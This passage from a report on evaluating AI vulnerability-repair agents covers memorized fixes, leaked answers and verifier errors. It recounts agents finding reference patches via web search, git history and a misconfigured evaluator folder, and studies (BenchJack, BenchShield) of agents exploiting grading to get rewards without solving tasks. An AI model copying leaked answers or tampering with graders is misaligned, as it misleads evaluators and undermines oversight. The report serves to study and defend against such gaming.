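1. Reverse the developers' fix, which produces a change that puts the flaw back.
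2. Try this change on a newer version of the project. If the surrounding lines have changed, look for a match using fewer of them, and accept a match only if it is unique.
3. Check that the program compiles, that the PoC causes the original sanitizer error and that the developers' fix removes it.
4. If all of this works, try a version from the newer half of the remaining history. If it doesn't, try the older half. Continue until no newer version works.

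The developers' old patch may still fit the transplanted code, so the second stage rewrites the code around the flaw without changing what it does. One tool renames variables, restructures loops, swaps blocks and operands, and inserts distracting code. Another makes a less mechanical change, such as moving a condition into a new function. When a rewrite broke the program, the researchers repaired it by hand. They also adapted the reference patch to the new code.

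Applied to the file server, such a rewrite might produce this:

```python
BASE = "/srv/shared"

def locate(item):
    return os.path.join(BASE, item)

def download(item):
    return send_file(locate(item))

def preview(item):
    return send_first_lines(locate(item))
```

Patch D no longer applies because the lines it replaced are gone, but an agent that recalls the idea behind D can put the same path check in `locate`. The repair is also easier now because one edit protects both handlers. A mutation can therefore change a task's difficulty as well as its appearance, which makes scores on the old and new versions hard to compare.

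For a bug like the one in mruby, the useful thing to remember is that the compiler used the wrong limit. An agent that remembers this could still skip most of the search for the fault, even if the variables were renamed. The two stages probably prevent literal copying better than they prevent recall.

On PatchBench, DiffBLEU flagged none of Codex's patches, 1.4% of Claude Code's and 0.9% of those from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. These low rates may mean that altering the tasks stopped agents from reproducing old fixes, but they may also reflect which flaws PatchBench includes. Unlike SEC-bench, it keeps only flaws whose fix lies away from the crash stack. Agents often edit the wrong place in such cases, which would also make their patches look less like the reference. Testing the same agents on the same flaws in their original and altered forms would better isolate the effect of the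 alterations.

Newly created flaws have no published fixes to recall. For the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, security experts wrote 63 flaws by hand, 40 in C projects and 23 in Java. Shen and colleagues consider this too expensive at a larger scale, and their partly automated procedure produced 213 tasks.

For each CWE-bench task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also inserted a new vulnerability into an open-source repository with a real CVE. An agent might recognise the project and apply the fix for the old CVE, so they checked that every verifier rejects that fix. Remembering the original program might still help a model notice which lines have changed.

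Once someone publishes the solution to a new flaw, later models may train on it. CWE-bench has 100 public tasks, released with their reference patches, and 150 private ones. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets is a way to detect future memorization, since a model trained on the public solutions should do noticeably better on the public tasks.

In the first results, agents' scores on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Six of the eleven agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, as one would expect if none had trained on either set. The largest difference for any one agent was 7.8 points, so a later model's gap would have to be considerably larger than that before memory became the obvious explanation.

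All the PatchBench tasks are public, so future models may train on them. Shen and colleagues propose repeating the transplant and mutation on newly discovered vulnerabilities, which would keep supplying tasks without published solutions.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Le and colleagues documented three runs in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the answer to a task while working on it.

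The first run involved xz, a compression package for Go, in which a function could be made to read unlimited input. Claude Code's web tools were on, as they are by default. After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests about the function, the last of which retrieved the maintainers' patch. It then submitted a fix and cited the page it had used. The agent's fix passed both the PoC check and the developer's test.

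In the second run, the agent had the full git history of bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from HTML. The bug report described the return of an earlier flaw and included its issue number. The agent searched the history for that number and found a commit with the change needed to fix the new bug. Its edits followed that commit almost line by line, and the patch again passed both checks.

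In the third run, a simple configuration mistake exposed the reference patch. The agent had full administrator rights and was asked to fix a null-pointer bug in PHP. It was instructed to look in a folder for information about building and testing the project, but that folder also held the evaluator's files. A configuration file there gave the location of the reference patch, and the agent's edits matched that patch exactly.

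None of this behaviour is necessarily malicious. Le and colleagues point out that a developer asked to fix a returning bug would also look up the earlier fix. Searching the web for a known vulnerability is equally sensible, and a company that wants an agent to apply published fixes to its own software may want to test that skill. But a newly discovered flaw has no published fix, so a score earned this way would be a poor guide to how well the agent handles new flaws.

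These individual examples do not show how often each kind of leak occurs. Le and colleagues estimate that misconfigured permissions affected about 5% of cases in a full run. Even that could change a ranking when the leading agents' scores are as close as they are on CWE-bench. If developers use the results for training, they also reward the model for copying.

### Closing the routes to the answer

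The evaluation software has to block the network for the whole container, because an agent whose web tools are switched off can still download files if it can run shell commands. In the default setup that Le and colleagues use, the container can reach only a server that forwards requests to the model. CWE-bench has a similar restriction. Because the agent can't download a missing library, whoever prepares the task has to install everything the build needs in advance.

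Le and colleagues leave the agent only one commit so that it can't find answers in the git history. Removing only the commits made after the bug would not have helped with bluemonday, where the revealing commit was older. A single-commit history also removes legitimate information, such as why someone wrote a piece of code in a particular way. This makes the task somewhat less realistic but the score easier to interpret.

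The third safeguard is separate storage. The agent receives a folder containing only the material it may use, such as the bug report and build scripts. The reference patch and hidden tests become available in the evaluator's container after the agent has finished.

Many benchmarks lack these protections. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets used in vulnerability-repair research, not including CWE-bench or PatchBench. None blocked network access at the container level. Six kept the full git history. The developers of a seventh, PatchAgent, removed the history from one copy of the source code but not from the copy the agent could read.

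SEC-bench is one of the six, which suggests another explanation for the DiffBLEU results. If the agents' copies of the repositories kept their full history, some agents may have found the developers' fix there, which the models without repository access could not have done. Part of the rise from 11% to 25% might then come from looking up the fix instead of recalling it.

### Interference with grading

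An agent that can change the verifier's files or results may pass without a correct patch. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, used an automated tool called BenchJack to audit ten popular agent benchmarks for such weaknesses. The benchmarks covered general software engineering, web browsing and other computer tasks, but none focused on vulnerability repair. BenchJack reported 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task.

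These results show what a determined attacker could do, not how often agents do it in ordinary use. Many of the most serious flaws arose because benchmarks ran the agent and the verifier in the same environment or trusted results that the agent's code could influence.

Benchmarks with a weak basic design were hard to repair. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent fix each of the ten benchmarks, then ran the audit again. The fixes blocked nearly all of the original exploits, but on six benchmarks the second audit found new exploits that affected more than half as many tasks as the original ones had. The other four benchmarks had better separation between the agent and the verifier. After three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of the four were still exploitable, and in two of them the tool found no working exploit.

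Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, started with more than 31,000 public runs on three general agent benchmarks and had people examine 456 of them in detail. Of these, 314 (69%) contained at least one attempt to get the reward by some means other than doing the intended task. The sample included runs in which someone had deliberately prompted the agent to exploit the benchmark, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often ordinary agents cheat. The definition of an attempt was also broader than interference with grading and included copying leaked answers.

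The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, usually after the agent had done some legitimate work. Checking the environment at the start or reading the final answer would therefore miss many attempts.

### How much isolation helps

Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much protection common safeguards would have provided. They traced each recorded exploit to see whether a given safeguard alone would have prevented it. The table shows the results by task. A task counts as protected only if the safeguard blocks every recorded exploit of that kind.

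| Safeguard | Tasks protected |
|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82–95%, for each of four kinds of weakness |
| Run the agent as an ordinary user | About half of those where it could read hidden information or alter trusted files |
| Make the task's files read-only | About a third of those where it could alter trusted files |
| Block network access | About 2% |
| Restrict low-level system privileges | About 2% |

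The four kinds of weakness in the first row are access to hidden information, control over trusted files, unauthorised input to the verifier and control over the reported result. Hiding the verifier's files until grading starts gave most of the protection against access to hidden information.

Blocking the network made little difference here because most of the recorded exploits were local. The advice for vulnerability benchmarks still holds, because the answer to a historical bug is often easy to find online. The estimates may be too optimistic because they assume that an agent won't look for another route when one is blocked.

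For a vulnerability benchmark, the safeguards lead to a grading procedure along these lines:

1. Stop the agent and copy its source changes into a clean version of the project, in a new container that the agent has never used.
2. Restore the tests and grading scripts from a protected copy.
3. Build the program, then run the attacks and functional tests. A process outside the patched program should record the results.
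4. Give a pass only when every required result is present and valid.

The second step matters because some benchmarks run a project's tests on the files the agent leaves behind. Le and colleagues name four, including PatchAgent and Vul4J, and note that an agent could change or delete a test accidentally or deliberately. Restoring the test files, as their evaluator does, also avoids conflicts with tests the agent has written. However, restoring every file could undo changes that a genuine fix may need, such as an edit to a build script.

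The third step is difficult because the verifier has to run the patched program, part of which the agent wrote. Using a new container removes anything the agent left elsewhere, but the submitted code still runs during grading. If the program can write its own test results, the grade still depends on the agent's honesty.

Isolation does not solve two of the problems that Zheng and colleagues identified. The fourth step addresses the first, a verifier that treats an error or a missing result as a pass. The second is a test that does not capture the intended task. A patch that only suppresses the crash can pass such a test without touching anything off limits.

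### Checking the run as well as the patch

A benchmark can also record each run and check the records afterwards for forbidden access. BenchShield collects these records from the evaluation software, so they include information missing from the agent's transcript, such as which files reached the verifier and where the reward came from.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 144 runs, including honest attempts and replays of known exploits. It gave no verdict on 18 of them because the evidence was missing or contradictory. It classified 96% of the other 126 correctly and certified none of the 60 exploit runs as clean. A language model given only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. Reading transcripts alone is therefore a weak safeguard, at least with the setup they tested.

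The full analysis costs about $5 to $10 per run, more than any agent's average cost per attempt on CWE-bench. A simpler version checks only the recorded events, needs no language model and takes less than two minutes, so a benchmark could apply it to every submission. The full system wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks with an exploitable weakness, so someone should examine the evidence before removing a flagged result from a leaderboard.

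## How often the verifiers themselves are wrong

A verifier can misjudge a patch even when the agent that wrote it did not try to cheat. The verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong patches it passes, and its false-reject rate is the share of correct patches it fails.

Suppose an agent submits 100 patches, of which 40 are correct, and the verifier passes 95% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones. Then 38 correct patches and 18 wrong ones pass. The agent scores 56%, although it repaired only 40% of the flaws. About 68% of the passing patches are correct. The next table shows results from the same verifier for a weaker and a stronger agent.

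| Correct patches per 100 | Reported score | Share of passing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5% | 26% |
| 40 | 56% | 68% |
| 80 | 82% | 93% |

A pass from this verifier is therefore good evidence about a strong agent's patch and poor evidence about a weak agent's.

If *c* is the share of correct patches, *a* the false-accept rate and *r* the false-reject rate, the reported score is

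p = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

Anyone who knows the error rates can work backwards to the true share:

c = (p − a) / (1 − r − a)

For the first example, this gives (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40. When every agent has the same two error rates, and those rates add up to less than 1, the errors shrink the gaps between agents' scores but don't change the agents' ranking.

Verifier errors can change how agents rank if one agent's wrong patches are harder to detect. Suppose the verifier passes 95% of correct patches from two agents. The first agent's patches are correct 50% of the time, and 10% of its wrong patches pass, so it scores 52.5%. The second agent's patches are correct only 45% of the time, but 30% of its wrong patches pass, so it scores about 59% and ranks higher.

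### Wrong patches that pass

Zhang, Park and colleagues, whose reviewers found the libavif patch that produced wrong colours, studied patches in the context of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). The reviewers judged 20 of 53 Claude Code patches (38%) to be semantically incorrect, although they could pass every automatic check. The figure was 26 of 57 (46%) for a second agent, MultiRetrieval, and 16% to 21% for the more accurate systems in the competition. Shen and colleagues cite the study for a range of 16% to 38% across patches from Claude Code and Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis. That range combines results from different settings and leaves out the highest one.

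These percentages are shares of the patches that passed, so they are not false-accept rates. Calculating a false-accept rate also requires the number of wrong patches that the checks rejected. If the checks had rejected 20 wrong patches from Claude Code, the false-accept rate would be 20 of 40 wrong patches, or 50%. If they had rejected 80, it would be 20 of 100, or 20%.

The competition's security test was fairly demanding. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the attacks found by all seven teams. This was a change from the semifinal, where a team needed its own working attack to get credit for a patch.

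Other reviews of passing patches found smaller shares of faulty ones.

| Checks that the patches had passed | Reviewers | Patches they faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit tests and functional tests | Bui and colleagues | 6 of 104 (6%) |
| PoC, regression suite and developer's test | Yu and colleagues | 172 of 1,702 (10%) |
| PoC, project tests and 12 hours of fuzzing | Wang, Basque and colleagues | 34 of 153 (22%) |
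| All automatic checks, Claude Code | Zhang, Park and colleagues | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| All automatic checks, MultiRetrieval | Zhang, Park and colleagues | 26 of 57 (46%) |

The table can't rank the verifiers, because the agents, the bugs and the reviewers' standards all differed.

Meta's review of AutoPatchBench also covered patches that the comparison of program states had rejected, so it gives a false-accept rate. The comparison accepted 7 of 39 wrong patches, or 18%. This rate covers only the last step of the verifier, since all 39 had already survived the fuzzing.

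### Exploits that test the wrong thing

A verifier can also err because its exploit does not trigger the intended vulnerability. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited 102 exploit cases that an earlier project had produced with language models. Each case has a script that sets up a vulnerable program, attacks it and reports the result. Chen took 30 cases that showed signs of a successful attack and ran the same exploit in each against a build meant to contain the fix. The signs were still there in 20 of them.

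One exploit targeted CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that a malformed message can trigger. The script called an internal function with a null argument, which crashes any version of OpenSSL, instead of sending such a message. A comment in the code described this as simulating the vulnerability. Another script, for the Rust language, counted a deliberate error in its own test code as the flaw.

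Verification scripts can also record a successful attack as a failure. The exploit for Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, ran the attacker's command, but the script recorded a failure because it checked for a marker file that the command never created.

Chen compared the scripts' success reports with the results on the patched builds. The scripts reported success in 6 of the 10 cases where the signal disappeared after patching and in 11 of the 20 where it remained, so these reports were almost useless for judging whether the exploit had triggered the right flaw. Chen also ran 19 of the scripts with harmless input, and 7 still reported an attack.

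The audit probably overstates the number of faulty exploits. Some of the "patched" builds contained no fix because the old package sources no longer had one, so an exploit should still work on those builds. All 102 cases also come from a single project, and Chen describes the results as exploratory.

If a benchmark scored patches with these scripts, an exploit that crashes every version of OpenSSL would fail every correct patch, and a script that misses a successful attack would pass patches that leave the program vulnerable. Benchmarks usually require the vulnerable program to fail and the reference patch to pass, and this check would catch both examples.

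### Correct patches that fail

Le and colleagues describe a false reject unrelated to the quality of the patch. Claude Code fixed the root cause of a vulnerability in Fiber, a web framework for Go, then extended an existing test to cover the fix and added an import that the test needed.

The maintainers had changed the same test and added the same import in their own commit. When the verifier tried to insert the maintainers' version, the lines it was supposed to replace were gone, so the insertion failed. The verifier recorded a failed test, although the test had never run.

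Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Many of those patches would have failed the developer's test anyway, so the share wrongly rejected was lower. Collisions are more likely when an agent writes tests for its fix, which is good practice, so a model trained on these verdicts could learn to stop writing tests. A verifier should restore the original test files before grading and report any test it could not install as an evaluation error, not as a failed patch.

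An agent can also run out of time because of a fault in the evaluation. Le and colleagues noticed that Claude Code was taking far longer than its commands required. Before running each shell command, it sent the command to a second model for a safety check. The researchers had not set up access to that model, so each request hung for about two minutes before Claude Code ran the command. At that rate, 30 commands waste an hour. The delay did not appear in the agent's transcript, so someone reading the results would have blamed the model.

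More often, false rejects come from tests that accept only a particular implementation. The best evidence comes from general coding tasks, where more people have checked the tests. The 90 patches used in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) had all passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, but a second set of tests, SWE-ABS, had labelled 60 of them wrong and 30 correct. Both sets of tests gave the same labels in each of three runs.

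Each label was then rechecked by asking whether the failing test checked something the task required and whether the patch behaved like the official fix. Eight of the 60 patches labeled wrong were correct. In seven of those cases, the test checked a detail such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message, and in the eighth the test was broken. Three of the 30 patches labeled correct were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test had tried. About 13% of the rejections and 10% of the acceptances were therefore mistakes, even though the verdicts were perfectly repeatable.

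In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These problems make up 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark is lower, because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed. But even if every other problem were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have faulty tests.

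The same approach would suit vulnerability benchmarks, because a task that no agent solves may be very hard or may have a verifier that rejects correct patches. In PatchBench, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents, and in CWE-bench, 20 of the 250 tasks were not solved by any agent. Someone looking for false rejects could start with those tasks.

### Testing a verifier before using it

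The before-and-after rule can't show whether a verifier accepts other correct patches or rejects wrong ones that resemble the reference.

Reference patches also need checking. Wei and colleagues had four security researchers go through the developers' fixes for 1,000 vulnerabilities and keep only the changes each repair needed. A second team of eight senior experts then reviewed the results and found that 103 patches, about 10%, needed revising. Some still had the wrong set of changes, and others were inappropriate fixes.

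A more thorough check of the verifier uses several correct and several wrong patches. For the file server, it might look like this.

| Program given to the verifier | Expected verdict | What the opposite verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The original server | Fail | The attacks do not work |
| Patch D | Pass | The tests reject the reference patch |
| Patch D with a different error message | Pass | A test depends on the wording |
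| The same path check, placed in the shared function that sends files, with an equivalent check for previews | Pass | A test depends on where the fix is |
| Patch A | Fail | No test tries an absolute path |
| Patch B | Fail | No test requests an ordinary download |
| Patch C | Fail | No test attacks the preview handler |

Benchmark developers have to anticipate the patches agents will submit, and they will miss some. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore used agents' actual patches to improve the verifiers in CWE-bench.

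They gave each patched repository to a panel of language-model agents acting as judges. Each judge worked in its own copy, where it could read the code, build the project and run the tests. It also received the reference patch and a description of what a correct fix had to do. A judge accepted a patch only if it met five conditions:

- It closes the vulnerability.
- It leaves ordinary features working.
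- It blocks variants of the attack that the verifier does not try.
- It repairs the software instead of manipulating the grading.
- The patched program builds and runs.

When the panel of judges and the verifier disagreed, a person reviewed the patch. If the verifier had accepted an incomplete repair, the team added an attack to catch it. If the verifier had rejected a valid repair because its structure differed from the reference, the team replaced the structural check with a test of the program's behaviour. When the judges were wrong, the team corrected their instructions instead. The judges helped improve the verifiers but do not affect an agent's score.

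This process can find errors that the before-and-after rule misses, but only when the panel and the verifier disagree. If both accept the same wrong patch, nobody looks at it. The judges could see the verifier's result before they decided, which makes such shared errors more likely.

To guard against memorized answers, the team requires each verifier to reject the published fix for the repository's original vulnerability. This also tests the verifier itself, but the test is easy because the published fix addresses a different flaw from the one the team inserted. A patch that repaired only some of the vulnerable places would be a harder and more useful test.

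Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues work for Collinear AI, which runs the benchmark, so an independent check would be valuable. In their paper, they report no false-accept or false-reject rate for the finished verifiers, nor how many disagreements the reviewers examined or how many errors the reviewers corrected. The careful process is a reason to expect fewer errors than in a benchmark without one, but it doesn't show how many remain.

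### Estimating the error rates from a sample

Outsiders could measure the verifiers' error rates on the public part of CWE-bench. The team released the verifiers, the reference patches and 4,400 recorded attempts, with each attempt's final patch and verifier log.

A reviewer would need to examine both passing and failing patches. Suppose 60% of attempts pass, and experts review 100 random passes and 100 random failures without seeing the verdicts. They find that 10 of the passes are wrong and 5 of the failures are correct. Scaled to 100 attempts, the results would be:

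| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 54 | 2 | 56 |
| Wrong patches | 6 | 38 | 44 |

The false-accept rate is 6 of 44 incorrect fixes, or about 14%, and the false-reject rate is 2 of 56 correct fixes, or about 4%. Reviewing only the fixes that passed would reveal the 6 false accepts but neither total. Most published reviews cover only those fixes, so they rarely yield an error rate.

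A sample of 100 patches gives only a rough estimate of a verifier's error rate. If experts find 5 wrong verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The sample should also cover many tasks, since one faulty test can produce the same error in every attempt at its task.

### Language models as judges

Expert review is slow, and runnable tests are hard to build, so some researchers ask a language model whether a patch is correct. Wei and colleagues tested this approach on PatchEval. They gave every candidate patch to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, along with the reference patch and information about the vulnerability, and compared the models' answers with the security and unit test results.

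The judges agreed with the tests on 76% to 81% of patches, depending on the judge and on which model had written the patches. Most of the patches failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues nonetheless conclude that a judge can be a practical substitute for the tests when an approximate answer is enough.

The counts below show the judges' errors separately. They are calculated from the published totals and agreement rates, and combine patches from three models.

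| Judge | Approved, of patches that passed the tests | Approved, of patches that failed the tests | Share of approvals that had failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45 of 139 (32%) | 48 of about 550 (9%) | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 60 of 139 (43%) | 71 of about 550 (13%) | 54% |

If the tests were right, both judges rejected most of the correct patches, and more than half of the patches they approved were wrong. The tests can be wrong too, so the judges may have been right in some of these disagreements, but not in all of them. For example, a judge approved a patch for the monitoring tool Grafana because it built the database connection more safely. The patched program didn't compile, because the patch used a package it hadn't imported.

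Wei and colleagues also found that judges rejected valid patches that looked different from the reference. Tests that depend on one particular implementation have the same weakness, although a judge could in principle recognise an equivalent repair.

Using several models as judges may not help much, because models that make the same mistake will outvote one that doesn't. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite *Fixing, Breaking, or Faking It?*, a 2026 study by Deininger and Slany of patches in four programming languages, as evidence that judges' verdicts can match one another but conflict with the results of tests that run the code.

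The judges in the PatchEval experiment date from 2025 and could only read the patches. Newer models may do better, and an agent that can compile the program would have noticed the missing import in Grafana. The CWE-bench panels could compile programs, but their error rates are unpublished, so it is unclear how much more reliable this made them.
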